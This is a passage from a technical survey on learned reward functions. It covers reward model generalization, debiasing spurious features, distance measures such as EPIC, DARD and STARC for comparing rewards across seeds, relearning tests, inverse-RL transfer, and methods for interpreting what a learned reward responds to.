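| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On RewardMATH, implicit models and models with a linear head were equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind, but the linear-head models were 47 points more accurate on other mathematical solutions. On UltraFeedback, the implicit models were already about 11 points less accurate on held-out data of the same kind, so the choice of head affected estimation error as well as generalization. When the subject changed, however, the implicit models trained on UltraFeedback were about 10 points more accurate. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that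 advantage to future work.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do badly because they have to learn both. An implicit model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so an initial probability of 10⁻²⁰ would still be negligible after training.

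They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point exactly once. Implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and explicit models 98.0%, but the implicit models didn't generate a single correct cycle. Further experiments showed that neither the reference model π_ref nor the implicit reward's use of hidden representations from the middle of an answer caused the gap.

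### Declaring a feature spurious

A developer can also break a tie by supplying information that the comparisons lack. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this by naming a feature S that should not affect the reward, such as length or a flattering phrase. The paper assumes that hidden factors generate each text, and that some depend on S while the rest are independent of it. It proves that one can recover the information in the independent factors if the distribution of the other factors varies enough with S.

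Their method, CARD, trains an encoder that splits the representation of a text into two parts and penalizes any dependence between the first part and S. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from only the first part. The penalty is an explicit tie-break, but it can discard too much. In the earlier example, accuracy and length rise together, so if length is the named feature, the method treats accuracy as spurious too.

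In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly accompanied preferred answers in training but not in the tests. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size in training. The tests weakened or reversed this link. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test conditions, averaged over eight runs.

| Reward model | Flattering phrase | Shoe reviews |
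|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Plain reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

On the shoe reviews, the plain reward model reached 31%, and one trained on both parts of CARD's representation reached 55%. Dropping the spurious part added only 5 points, so most of the improvement came from the new representation itself. However, dropping it also reduced a separate measure of reliance on the colour and size concepts from 0.42 to 0.15. The researchers used small, older language models and inserted the biases themselves. *One Bias After Another* reports mitigating only some of the biases it examined in state-of-the-art reward models.

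A second theorem by Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It uses several annotators, each of whom judges answers by a different subset of the hidden factors. If the annotators' rewards are linear and varied enough, one can identify the factors that all of them use. These are the genuine factors only if every annotator uses all the genuine ones and no spurious factor influences everyone. If all the annotators favour confident-sounding answers, for example, one can't tell from their choices whether they value confidence or are all misled by it.

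## Testing whether separate training runs learned the same reward

After a developer has settled on an architecture, penalties and a stopping rule, chance can still change the learned reward through the seed. To find out how much, the developer can repeat the training run and compare the results in five steps:

1. Train several reward networks that differ only in their seeds.
2. Remove the differences between them that never affect behaviour: constants, scale and shaping.
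3. Measure the distance between each pair of rewards. Five runs give ten pairs.
4. Freeze each reward and train fresh policies on it from scratch, which is known as relearning.
5. Repeat the relearning in a changed environment.

### Why equal returns during training show little

Comparing the returns of the policies trained alongside the rewards isn't enough to show that two runs learned the same reward, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user prefers them in that order. A reward that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A, so a seed that learned this ranking would get the same return in training as a seed that learned the user's. But if A becomes unreachable, the agent with the wrong ranking goes to C, the user's last choice.

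AIRL policies can earn equal returns even when their learned rewards fail to train good new policies in the same environment. Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL in the maze from Fu and colleagues, where its policies scored −5.43 with a state-only reward and −5.05 with a reward that also depended on the action. A policy trained on the true reward scored about the same (−5.19). When Gleave and colleagues froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them in the same maze, those policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. They suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps AIRL's own policy took, but not for the steps of a policy that starts from scratch.

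Fu and colleagues had found that a state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the true reward in a changed maze. Gleave and colleagues used a reward network with two hidden layers of 32 units, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear reward for their simulated robots. The implementations probably differed in other ways too, so we can't conclude that depth was the problem.

### EPIC: a common form for equivalent rewards

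Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares rewards without training a policy. It first puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄.

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random next state, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. The program draws the next state independently of s and the action, so many of these steps are impossible in the real environment.

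Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to M(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. All the Φ terms cancel when these changes are substituted into the formula. A constant added to the reward also cancels, because adding a constant is a special case of shaping.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps and converts it into a distance:

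distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so the distance doesn't depend on either reward's scale. The distance is 0 for ρ = 1, 0.22 for ρ = 0.9, 0.71 for ρ = 0 and 1 for ρ = −1. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the distance is almost a third of that between two uncorrelated rewards.

The three-state row shows both steps. The table compares the original reward with the version shaped by Φ(s2) = 5, using equal probabilities for all states and actions. The result depends on whether the reward network takes the next state as input. If it does, the shaping is computed from the state the agent reaches; otherwise, the shaped values are stored by state and action.

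| Step | Original | Shaped | Canonical form of both, with next state | Canonical original, state and action only | Canonical shaped, state and action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in s1 | 0 | 0 | −0.233 | −0.15 | −0.225 |
| s1 → s2 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.233 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| stay in s2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.233 | −0.20 | −0.275 |
| s2 → s3 | 1 | −4 | 0.467 | 0.35 | −1.75 |
| remain in s3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.15 | 0 |

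Without the canonical form, the correlation over these five steps is −0.74 and the distance is 0.93, so the two rewards look almost opposite. With the next state as an input, the canonical forms are identical and the EPIC distance is 0. With only the state and action as inputs, the correlation is −0.47 and the distance is 0.86.

Both results are right if the reward might be used in other environments. If someone swaps the controls in s1, only the state-action version misleads a new agent. An auditor must therefore give each reward network the same inputs it will receive in use.

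### The steps used for the comparison

The EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution, which determines how often each step is counted in the comparison. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. It equals the true reward in the maze except near one rarely visited spot, where it is larger than at the real goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for three coverage distributions. The last column gives the return of a fresh policy after a wall has moved, averaged over nine seeds. A policy trained on the true reward scored −6.59 in the changed maze.

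| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture of both | Return in the changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, the ranking is the same in every column, and the distances predict which rewards will work. Mirage looks nearly perfect on expert steps, but a policy trained on it fails. Its flaw shows up on the mixture because the expert actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones take it away from the goal. Steps from the demonstrations alone are therefore a poor basis for comparing seeds. The training data also already forced the networks to agree on those steps.

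Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one reward loses at most

16K‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ)

in return under the other reward R. K measures how much more often the optimal policies take any step than the coverage distribution includes it, and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward. The bound holds even for new dynamics, provided that the coverage is adequate, but it is loose. In the three-state row, with the five steps equally likely and ‖R‖ taken as the root-mean-square reward, K is 5 and the bound is about 360 times the distance. Since the largest possible loss from s1 is 0.9, the bound is informative only for distances below 0.0025.

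An EPIC distance of 0 between two rewards also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in every training setup. EPIC ignores added constants, but a constant matters when episodes end and no reward follows. It ignores scale too, which matters when the new policy is trained with a fixed entropy bonus. Before training new policies, it helps to give all the rewards the same standard deviation and to treat the ends of episodes in the same way.

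EPIC is quick enough to run on every pair of rewards. On a simple control task, a fast version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. Training policies for the same rewards took over four hours with three seeds.

### Bringing in the dynamics: DARD and STARC

EPIC evaluates a network on impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across a room. The training data doesn't constrain the network's output on these steps, so networks trained from two seeds can appear far apart because of steps that no agent will take. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the same kind of canonical form and the same Pearson distance but draws next states from a model of the environment.

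The tests used two tasks, one in which an agent has to reach a goal among bouncing balls and Reacher, which simulates an arm. One reward network learned from reward labels and another from synthetic preferences. The table gives the mean distance from the true reward over five runs, measured on steps from random actions, and the return of a new policy. Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 on the bouncing-balls task and 82.4 on Reacher.

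| Task and training signal | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Balls, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

With the balls, EPIC put both learned rewards at almost the distance expected for unrelated rewards, although both trained good policies. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the label-based network on shuffled steps like those EPIC uses, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which confirms that the large distance came from not training on such steps. On Reacher, DARD ranked the two rewards correctly and EPIC did not. But DARD's distances for the two differed by only 0.014, while the return fell from 82 to 33, so relearning is still needed to test a reward even when its distance is small.

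DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly compares noise. In the point maze, a well-fitted reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Making each time step five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) treats two rewards as equivalent in a given environment if they rank all policies in the same order. This happens if and only if the rewards differ only by shaping, positive scaling and changes that leave the expected reward of every state and action the same. The last group includes any change to the reward for impossible steps, and EPIC and DARD don't remove such changes.

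STARC is a family of distances. One way to compute the canonical form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where π is any fixed policy and V^π is its expected return under R. The result is then divided by its size to remove the scale. In the three-state row, let π always choose "stay". Under the shaped reward, V^π(s2) is −5 and V^π is 0 in the other states, so the canonical reward for moving from s2 to s3 is −4 + 5 = 1. The other four entries become 0, so the formula returns the original reward. This is the same calculation as setting the anchor action "stay" to zero, but here the anchor only provides a common reference for comparing two rewards.

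The next table gives the distance between the original and shaped rewards under each method. The STARC rows use half the Euclidean distance, so all values lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | With next state as input | State and action only |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson distance, no canonical form | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| EPIC | 0 | 0.86 |
| DARD | 0 | 0.88 |
| STARC, training dynamics | 0 | 0 |
| STARC, controls in s1 swapped | 0 | 0.63 |

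DARD doesn't give 0 for the state-action version because one term of its formula still combines a state with the successor of a different state. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and found the resulting errors were small in their experiments.

STARC gives a distance of 0 in the training environment because the two rewards rank all policies there in the same order, and a positive distance once the swap makes the rankings differ. When the environments where the reward will be used are known, the best approach is to compute STARC separately for each one. EPIC with broad coverage is more suitable when the future dynamics are unknown.

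Skalse and colleagues also prove that the STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A large distance therefore means that optimizing one reward can lead to a large loss under the other. They show that EPIC provides neither bound for their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. Gleave and colleagues noted that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by holding the environment fixed.

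The choice of method also affects how to interpret a disagreement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) reports a case where EPIC distinguished between learned rewards although the resulting policies were quite similar, and calls this a limitation of EPIC. That criticism is fair if the environment will stay the same, but if it might change, the large distance could be a useful warning.

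### Published distances between seeds

Few papers report the distance between the rewards that different seeds of one algorithm learn. Gleave and colleagues trained five AIRL seeds but kept only the one with the highest true return. Peng and colleagues report the spread of returns across runs in their maze experiments, and Eisenstein and colleagues report how often language reward models choose different answers, but neither result is a distance between rewards.

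Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, also compare seeds, but they compare the inferred planning depth rather than the reward. They extend AIRL to people who plan only a limited number of steps ahead and fit it to recordings of participants crossing a virtual road or overtaking on a highway. They use the agreement between three seeds to help decide how long to train the network that infers how far ahead a participant plans.

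The results of Wulfe and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how far apart the rewards from separate runs can be for one algorithm. In the bouncing-balls task, their preference-based rewards were on average 0.11 from the true reward. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so two such rewards can be at most 0.22 apart on average. The limit is approximate because each run collected its own data, which changes the steps used for the comparison.

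A small distance between rewards learned from different seeds doesn't show that they are right. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned with different techniques or data, arguing that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. That argument is much weaker for seeds of a single method, because they all use the same architecture, penalties and data. If a gradient penalty favours the wrong reward, for example, it does so in every run.

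### Relearning

Relearning tests whether a frozen reward can be used to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy's own actions determine which states it visits, so the test covers the states that matter in practice and can expose a high reward like Mirage's that a fixed set of steps would miss. But the new policy may also fail because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed. To check, one can score both the new policy and the original one under the learned reward. If the new policy has the higher learned return but behaves worse, the reward is at fault. If its learned return is lower, the algorithm failed to find a policy that the reward scores higher.

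Separating real differences between rewards from randomness in relearning requires training several policies on each reward. Suppose the returns of five policies trained on the same reward have a standard deviation of 10, and the five-policy averages have a standard deviation of 12 across rewards. Randomness in relearning alone would give the averages a standard deviation of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5, which leaves √(12² − 4.5²) ≈ 11.1 for real differences between the rewards.

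McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran an experiment with this structure on HalfCheetah. They trained reward models on 2,000 preferences between 50-step segments of behaviour, labelled from the true reward under the Bradley–Terry model. A policy called the sampler learned from the reward model while producing new segments for comparison. They varied the sampler's training budget (settings included 1 million and 8 million steps) but kept the number of comparisons constant. For each budget, they trained ten reward models and then five fresh policies on each.

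Larger budgets raised the sampler's true return but lowered that of the fresh policies. Choosing the budget by the sampler's return alone would therefore have selected the rewards that were worst for relearning.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data is responsible. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon became good, so nearly all the segments being compared had high true rewards. With 1 million steps, the segments ranged from poor to good. The model trained with the larger budget therefore had little data on how an agent starting from scratch should improve. This hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, as they could have done by adding poor segments to the large-budget data.

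Their second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid split into two rooms by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent received reward for staying in the inner room. They ran 20 seeds, with either a single reward network or the average of five. The sampler did about equally well in both cases.

With single networks, some of the new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With averages of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The program calculated the new policies exactly instead of training them by trial and error, so the failures must have come from the rewards.

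The samplers usually stayed in the inner room, so the data rarely covered the outer one. Single networks sometimes assigned high rewards to cells there, and the new policy went to those cells. McKinney and colleagues explain that averaging the networks' outputs reduces such random peaks. For example, suppose the inner room has a reward of 10, and each network's outputs in the 200 outer cells are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 200 will be about 13.7 on average, which is more than 10, so the agent leaves the inner room. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the expected peak to about 6.1, so the agent stays inside.

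Both environments are simple, the preferences were synthetic, and the true reward on HalfCheetah is essentially linear in the network's inputs. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small experiments may not help at a larger scale. On a smaller, 10 × 10 grid, they found that a larger budget didn't make the fresh policies worse, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps.

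### Relearning in a changed environment

Rewards that pass relearning in the original environment can still differ in ways that show up only under new dynamics, like the swapped controls in the three-state row. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in a small grid with a cliff. Two rewards have the same optimal policy there if every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward makes it worth taking a detour with a small penalty to stay away from the cliff, and the other doesn't.

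AIRL's transfer tests changed a maze or disabled some of a robot's legs. A useful change breaks a regularity that the reward might depend on, such as which action leads to which state, or blocks the place where the agent usually ends up. Each test covers only the changes that someone thought of. A distance like EPIC covers many changes at once, but it relies on the network's outputs for steps that may not have been in its training data, so it makes sense to use both.

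### Averaging rewards that disagree

If the runs disagree, the first remedy to try is averaging their rewards. The rewards need to be on the same scale first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the average. McKinney and colleagues normalized each network separately and trained each on a different random resample of the data.

Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly between runs, but it doesn't remove shaping or correct errors that all the runs share. In the three-state row, the average of the original and shaped rewards is the original reward shaped with Φ(s2) = 2.5. When this average is stored by state and action, pressing "forward" in s1 earns 2.25. After the swap, pressing "forward" forever has a return of 22.5 and leaving for the goal has a return of −1.35, so the agent is still stuck.

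### Collecting data that separates the rewards

New recordings of the expert can resolve disagreements between the learned rewards that averaging can't. To choose where to record, one can train a policy on each reward in several possible environments and pick the environment where the policies differ most. In the three-state row, a single recording of the expert leaving s1 after the swap would be strong evidence against the shaped reward stored by state and action.

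*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns Cao and colleagues' requirement that two experts' problems differ enough into a computable check. Both experts are soft-optimal and share a reward. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be their environments' transition matrices. The check places I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side and stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n because adding a constant to the reward never changes a policy.

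If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, a simpler check is to subtract every other action's transition matrix from the first action's, stack the differences and confirm that the result has rank n − 1. In the three-state row, the two actions' transition probabilities differ by (1, −1, 0) in s1, (0, 1, −1) in s2 and zero in s3. The rank is therefore 2, so two experts with different discount factors are enough. A single expert determines a state-only reward under the same rank condition.

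No number of experts is enough to determine the reward if the environment contains a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. The agent can't influence the weather, so adding a reward for sunshine changes none of its decisions. This ambiguity matters only if the reward is used somewhere the agent can influence the variable. The reward can become identifiable if the analyst restricts it to a weighted sum of a few known features. The paper also gives a weaker condition under which a reward that fits two experts is good enough for a particular third environment, even if it isn't fully determined.

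### Why the rank check is not enough for real data

The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly it can fail with a limited number of demonstrations. Its example has two states and two actions, with a true reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first expert's environment, actions have no effect. In the second expert's environment, one action in the bad state raises the probability of staying there by β, and no other choice has any effect.

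The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, both experts are nearly optimal under the true reward multiplied by −1. In a new environment, where the agent can choose to remain in the bad state but never leaves the good one, a policy trained on this reversed reward earns about 4.81 less than the best policy, whose return is about 16.2 including the entropy bonus. The printed formula for the new environment has the wrong state, but the loss of 4.81 matches the description here.

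With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the second expert chooses the better action in the bad state with probability 50.2% under the true reward and 49.8% under the reversed one. Distinguishing the two rewards reliably takes around 200,000 observed choices. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are about 64% and 35%, and around 50 choices are enough, although the rank is the same for both values of β.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles. In each environment, the possible shaping terms form a subspace of the reward space, and data from experts in two environments leave only the ambiguity that lies in both subspaces. The rank condition tests whether the subspaces share anything besides constants, while the principal angles measure how close they are to sharing more. If the subspaces nearly coincide in a direction other than the constants, a small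 error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward.

They use these angles to prove that if at least two experts' environments differ enough and the learned reward makes each expert close enough to optimal, a policy trained on that reward will be nearly optimal under any dynamics. They prove a similar guarantee for a single expert when the dynamics change only slightly. A developer with only one set of demonstrations can therefore justify reusing the reward in a slightly different environment, but not in one like the row with swapped controls.

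### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

When the new environment is known, taking it into account while learning the reward can help. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to transfer a reward using recorded transitions from both environments. The modular method estimates the reward from the expert's data, freezes it and then solves for the best policy in the new environment. The coupled method solves for the reward and the policy together.

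Both methods are minimax: they choose value functions to minimize violations of the soft-optimal model's equations, while choosing a second set of functions to expose the largest violations. In the modular method, any error left in the first problem carries directly into the reward for the second. In the coupled method, the second problem also influences the solution of the first, which cancels the main effect of that error. If the only error were a small one in the value function for the expert's environment, halving that error would halve its effect under the modular method and reduce the effect to roughly a quarter under the coupled one. Errors from estimating the transition probabilities remain in both methods. Hao and colleagues report that experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator agree with this theory.

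The coupled method makes estimation more accurate but doesn't help choose among rewards that fit the data equally well. Hao and colleagues first fix the average reward in each state under a chosen anchor policy, so both methods reach the same answer with unlimited data. If those fixed averages are wrong, both methods transfer the wrong reward, as they would in the three-state row with "forward" as the anchor action.

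The coupled method also needs the expert's data to cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment. It can't produce a reward in advance for an unseen environment, whereas the modular method can learn its reward without data from the new environment.

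## Finding out what a learned reward responds to

Distances and relearning can show that a reward is wrong, but not what it depends on. An auditor who knows which parts of the input affect the reward can predict failures in situations that no test has covered. The obvious first step is to plot the network's output, but the plot may be unreadable because of shaping, arbitrary values off the support, or the network's reliance on features that merely correlate with the right ones.

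### How each cause shows

Shaping spreads a goal's value over the steps that lead to it. In a plot, it appears as gains on entering certain states and matching losses on leaving them. Comparing two routes with the same start, end and number of steps T removes its effect. Shaping adds γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the discounted sum of rewards on both routes, so the difference between the two sums stays the same. In the three-state row, moving forward twice and then remaining in s3 earns 0.09 more than waiting once in s1 and then moving forward twice. This is true of the original reward and both shaped versions, although their individual entries look very different.

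Arbitrary values outside the support of the training data look like noise or isolated peaks, and they change with the seed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the EPIC distance to locate errors outside the training data. Rewards learned from noisy preference labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the reward-training steps, but further from it on the steps that new policies took. An auditor without the true reward can instead measure the EPIC distance between rewards learned with two seeds. If it is small on the training steps but large on a new policy's steps, the data probably did not determine the values on the new steps.

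When a reward relies on features that only correlate with the right ones, the mistake is harder to spot. The plot can look sensible and be much the same for every seed as long as the right and wrong features rise and fall together. The error appears only on inputs where they don't change together.

Removing shaping first makes sense because it requires no new data. The auditor subtracts any constant and searches for a simpler equivalent reward. The auditor then uses a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affect the output, to guess what the remaining reward depends on, and tests that guess on inputs that separate features that usually occur together.

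### Searching for a simpler equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search all shaped versions of a learned reward r for the one with the lowest cost J:

minimize J(r′) over Φ, where r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The search uses two kinds of cost function. The sparsity cost is the average of f(r′) over a chosen set of steps, and it favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smoothness cost is the average of f of the difference between consecutive rewards, and it favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In both, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The search adjusts only Φ, so it works with any reward network, however it was trained.

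Suppose a network has learned the three-state reward shaped with Φ(s2) = 5, plus 2 on every step. We first subtract 2, so that staying in s3 gives a reward of 0. We then choose a new potential Ψ that makes as many rewards as possible zero, with Ψ(s3) = 0 so that the reward for staying in s3 doesn't change. The rewards for waiting in s1 and s2 are zero only if Ψ(s1) = 0 and Ψ(s2) = −5. These values also cancel the reward for moving from s1 to s2, since 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. The reward for entering the goal becomes −4 + 5 = 1, as it was before shaping.

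| Step | Network's output | Constant subtracted | Fewest non-zero rewards | Smallest sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in s1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| s1 → s2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| stay in s2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| s2 → s3 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| remain in s3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other potential with Ψ(s3) = 0 leaves only one non-zero reward. Gradient descent can't minimize the number of non-zero rewards, so Jenner and Gleave use |x| or log(1 + |x|) instead. With all five steps weighted equally, both choices of f select the last column, where reaching the goal earns nothing and waiting earns a small negative reward. The absolute values in that column sum to 0.19, compared with 1 when only the step to the goal is rewarded. Minimizing |x| selects the single reward only if the data contain each kind of waiting more than about five times as often as the step to the goal.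 An expert's recordings contain hardly any waiting, and on the expert's steps alone the search would return a reward of zero everywhere. The steps should therefore include behaviour that the expert avoids.

### Results on shaped and learned rewards

Jenner and Gleave tested the search in 10 × 10 gridworlds. In one, the true reward was 1 on a single goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it by shaping it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. In each case, minimizing either cost recovered a reward close to the original. Both costs also worked for a denser reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

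Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the same gridworlds, rewards learned from preferences still looked noisy after the search, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned with AIRL were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the networks had not simply learned a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward. The search is useful even when it fails to simplify a reward because, if it found a good potential, the remaining noise must have a cause other than shaping.

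They had more success with mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They learned the rewards from synthetic preferences, some of which were based on a heavily shaped reward. The search made the plots much simpler, especially for the shaped reward, and the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. The noise that remained probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the search produced simple curves without noise when they applied it to shaped versions of the true reward.

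### The auditor's own tie-break

The simplest equivalent reward depends on how the auditor defines simplicity, and may not be what the network computes. In the table, two reasonable definitions lead to different rewards from the same network. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single cost function captures interpretability, and suggest showing the user the best reward under each of several cost functions.

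The objection matters little for predicting behaviour in the same environment, because all the rewards in the table have the same optimal policy there, as long as the constant also applies after the goal. The auditor can therefore use whichever is easiest to read. Training may still go differently, because shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to find. If the environment will never change, the auditor can simplify the reward further by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

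Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a similar argument for language models. They reconstruct a reward by training a network to pick out a fine-tuned model's answer from among the original model's answers. They acknowledge that many rewards could explain the change in behaviour, and try to find only one that does. Policies they trained on the reconstructed reward were about as good as the fine-tuned model, with win rates within 2 percentage points of 50%. This is evidence that the reconstructed reward predicts behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the original reward model used the same features.

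The reply fails when the dynamics change and the network takes only the state and action as input. After the controls in s1 are swapped, the single nonzero reward in the simplified version suggests that a new agent will walk to the goal, but the network's actual output keeps the agent in s1. Repeating the search with the new dynamics reveals the problem. Once the constant is subtracted, the potentials Ψ(s1) = −4.5 and Ψ(s2) = −5 give a reward of 4.95 for each step the agent stays in s1, 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. An auditor should therefore simplify the reward separately for each environment where it is meant to be used.

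*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) represents the reward as computer code instead of an opaque network. A language model writes the code within an evolutionary search for programs that explain the demonstrations. People can read and check the result, but many programs can fit the same demonstrations, and the language model's biases help determine which one is chosen.

### A gridworld reward with the wrong rule

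In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted networks directly to the true reward on an expert's steps, and the networks still learned surprising rules. Fitting the reward directly removed the ambiguity of inferring it from behaviour, because a reward with an added constant or shaping term would no longer match the true reward on those steps.

In their gridworld, an agent must reach a goal block that appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. It receives a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The network sees two 11 × 11 greyscale images, one from before each step and one from after. The true reward can be computed by finding the goal in the first image and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. However, the gradient of the network's output was much larger with respect to the pixels of the second image than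 to those of the first.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was using a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible in the second image and 1 if none is. The two rules agree on every training step, because there is only one goal and the agent hides it by standing on it. To separate them, they made images that could not occur in training:

| Change to the images | True reward | Network's output |
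|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | negative |

They then built an environment with a goal in both corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal and 0 otherwise, but the network's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Policies trained on the learned reward still had almost the same true returns as policies trained on the true one, probably because the learned reward is higher at a goal than elsewhere. Adding a small constant makes it positive at a goal and about 0 elsewhere, which is the true reward on a smaller scale.

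Michaud and colleagues describe another environment, which they did not run, where the rule would fail badly. The network gives a high reward whenever no goal is visible, so if touching some object removed all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent to touch it, and the agent's true return would be 0.

### The score display in Atari games

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks to predict when a player scores in two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The score display mattered most in Seaquest, where it changes at the same moment as the reward. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, where the display changes one step after the reward and so can't help the network predict it.

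When the score was hidden, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's became noisy. The next table gives the true returns of policies trained for 10 million steps. The reward networks had all learned with the score visible.

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
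| Seaquest, score visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The learned Seaquest reward was still of some use when the score was hidden. The policy trained on it reached 58% of the return from the true reward, compared with 41% when the score was visible. These percentages are uncertain because hiding the score also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. A player hardly needs the score, so random variation between runs may explain much of these drops.

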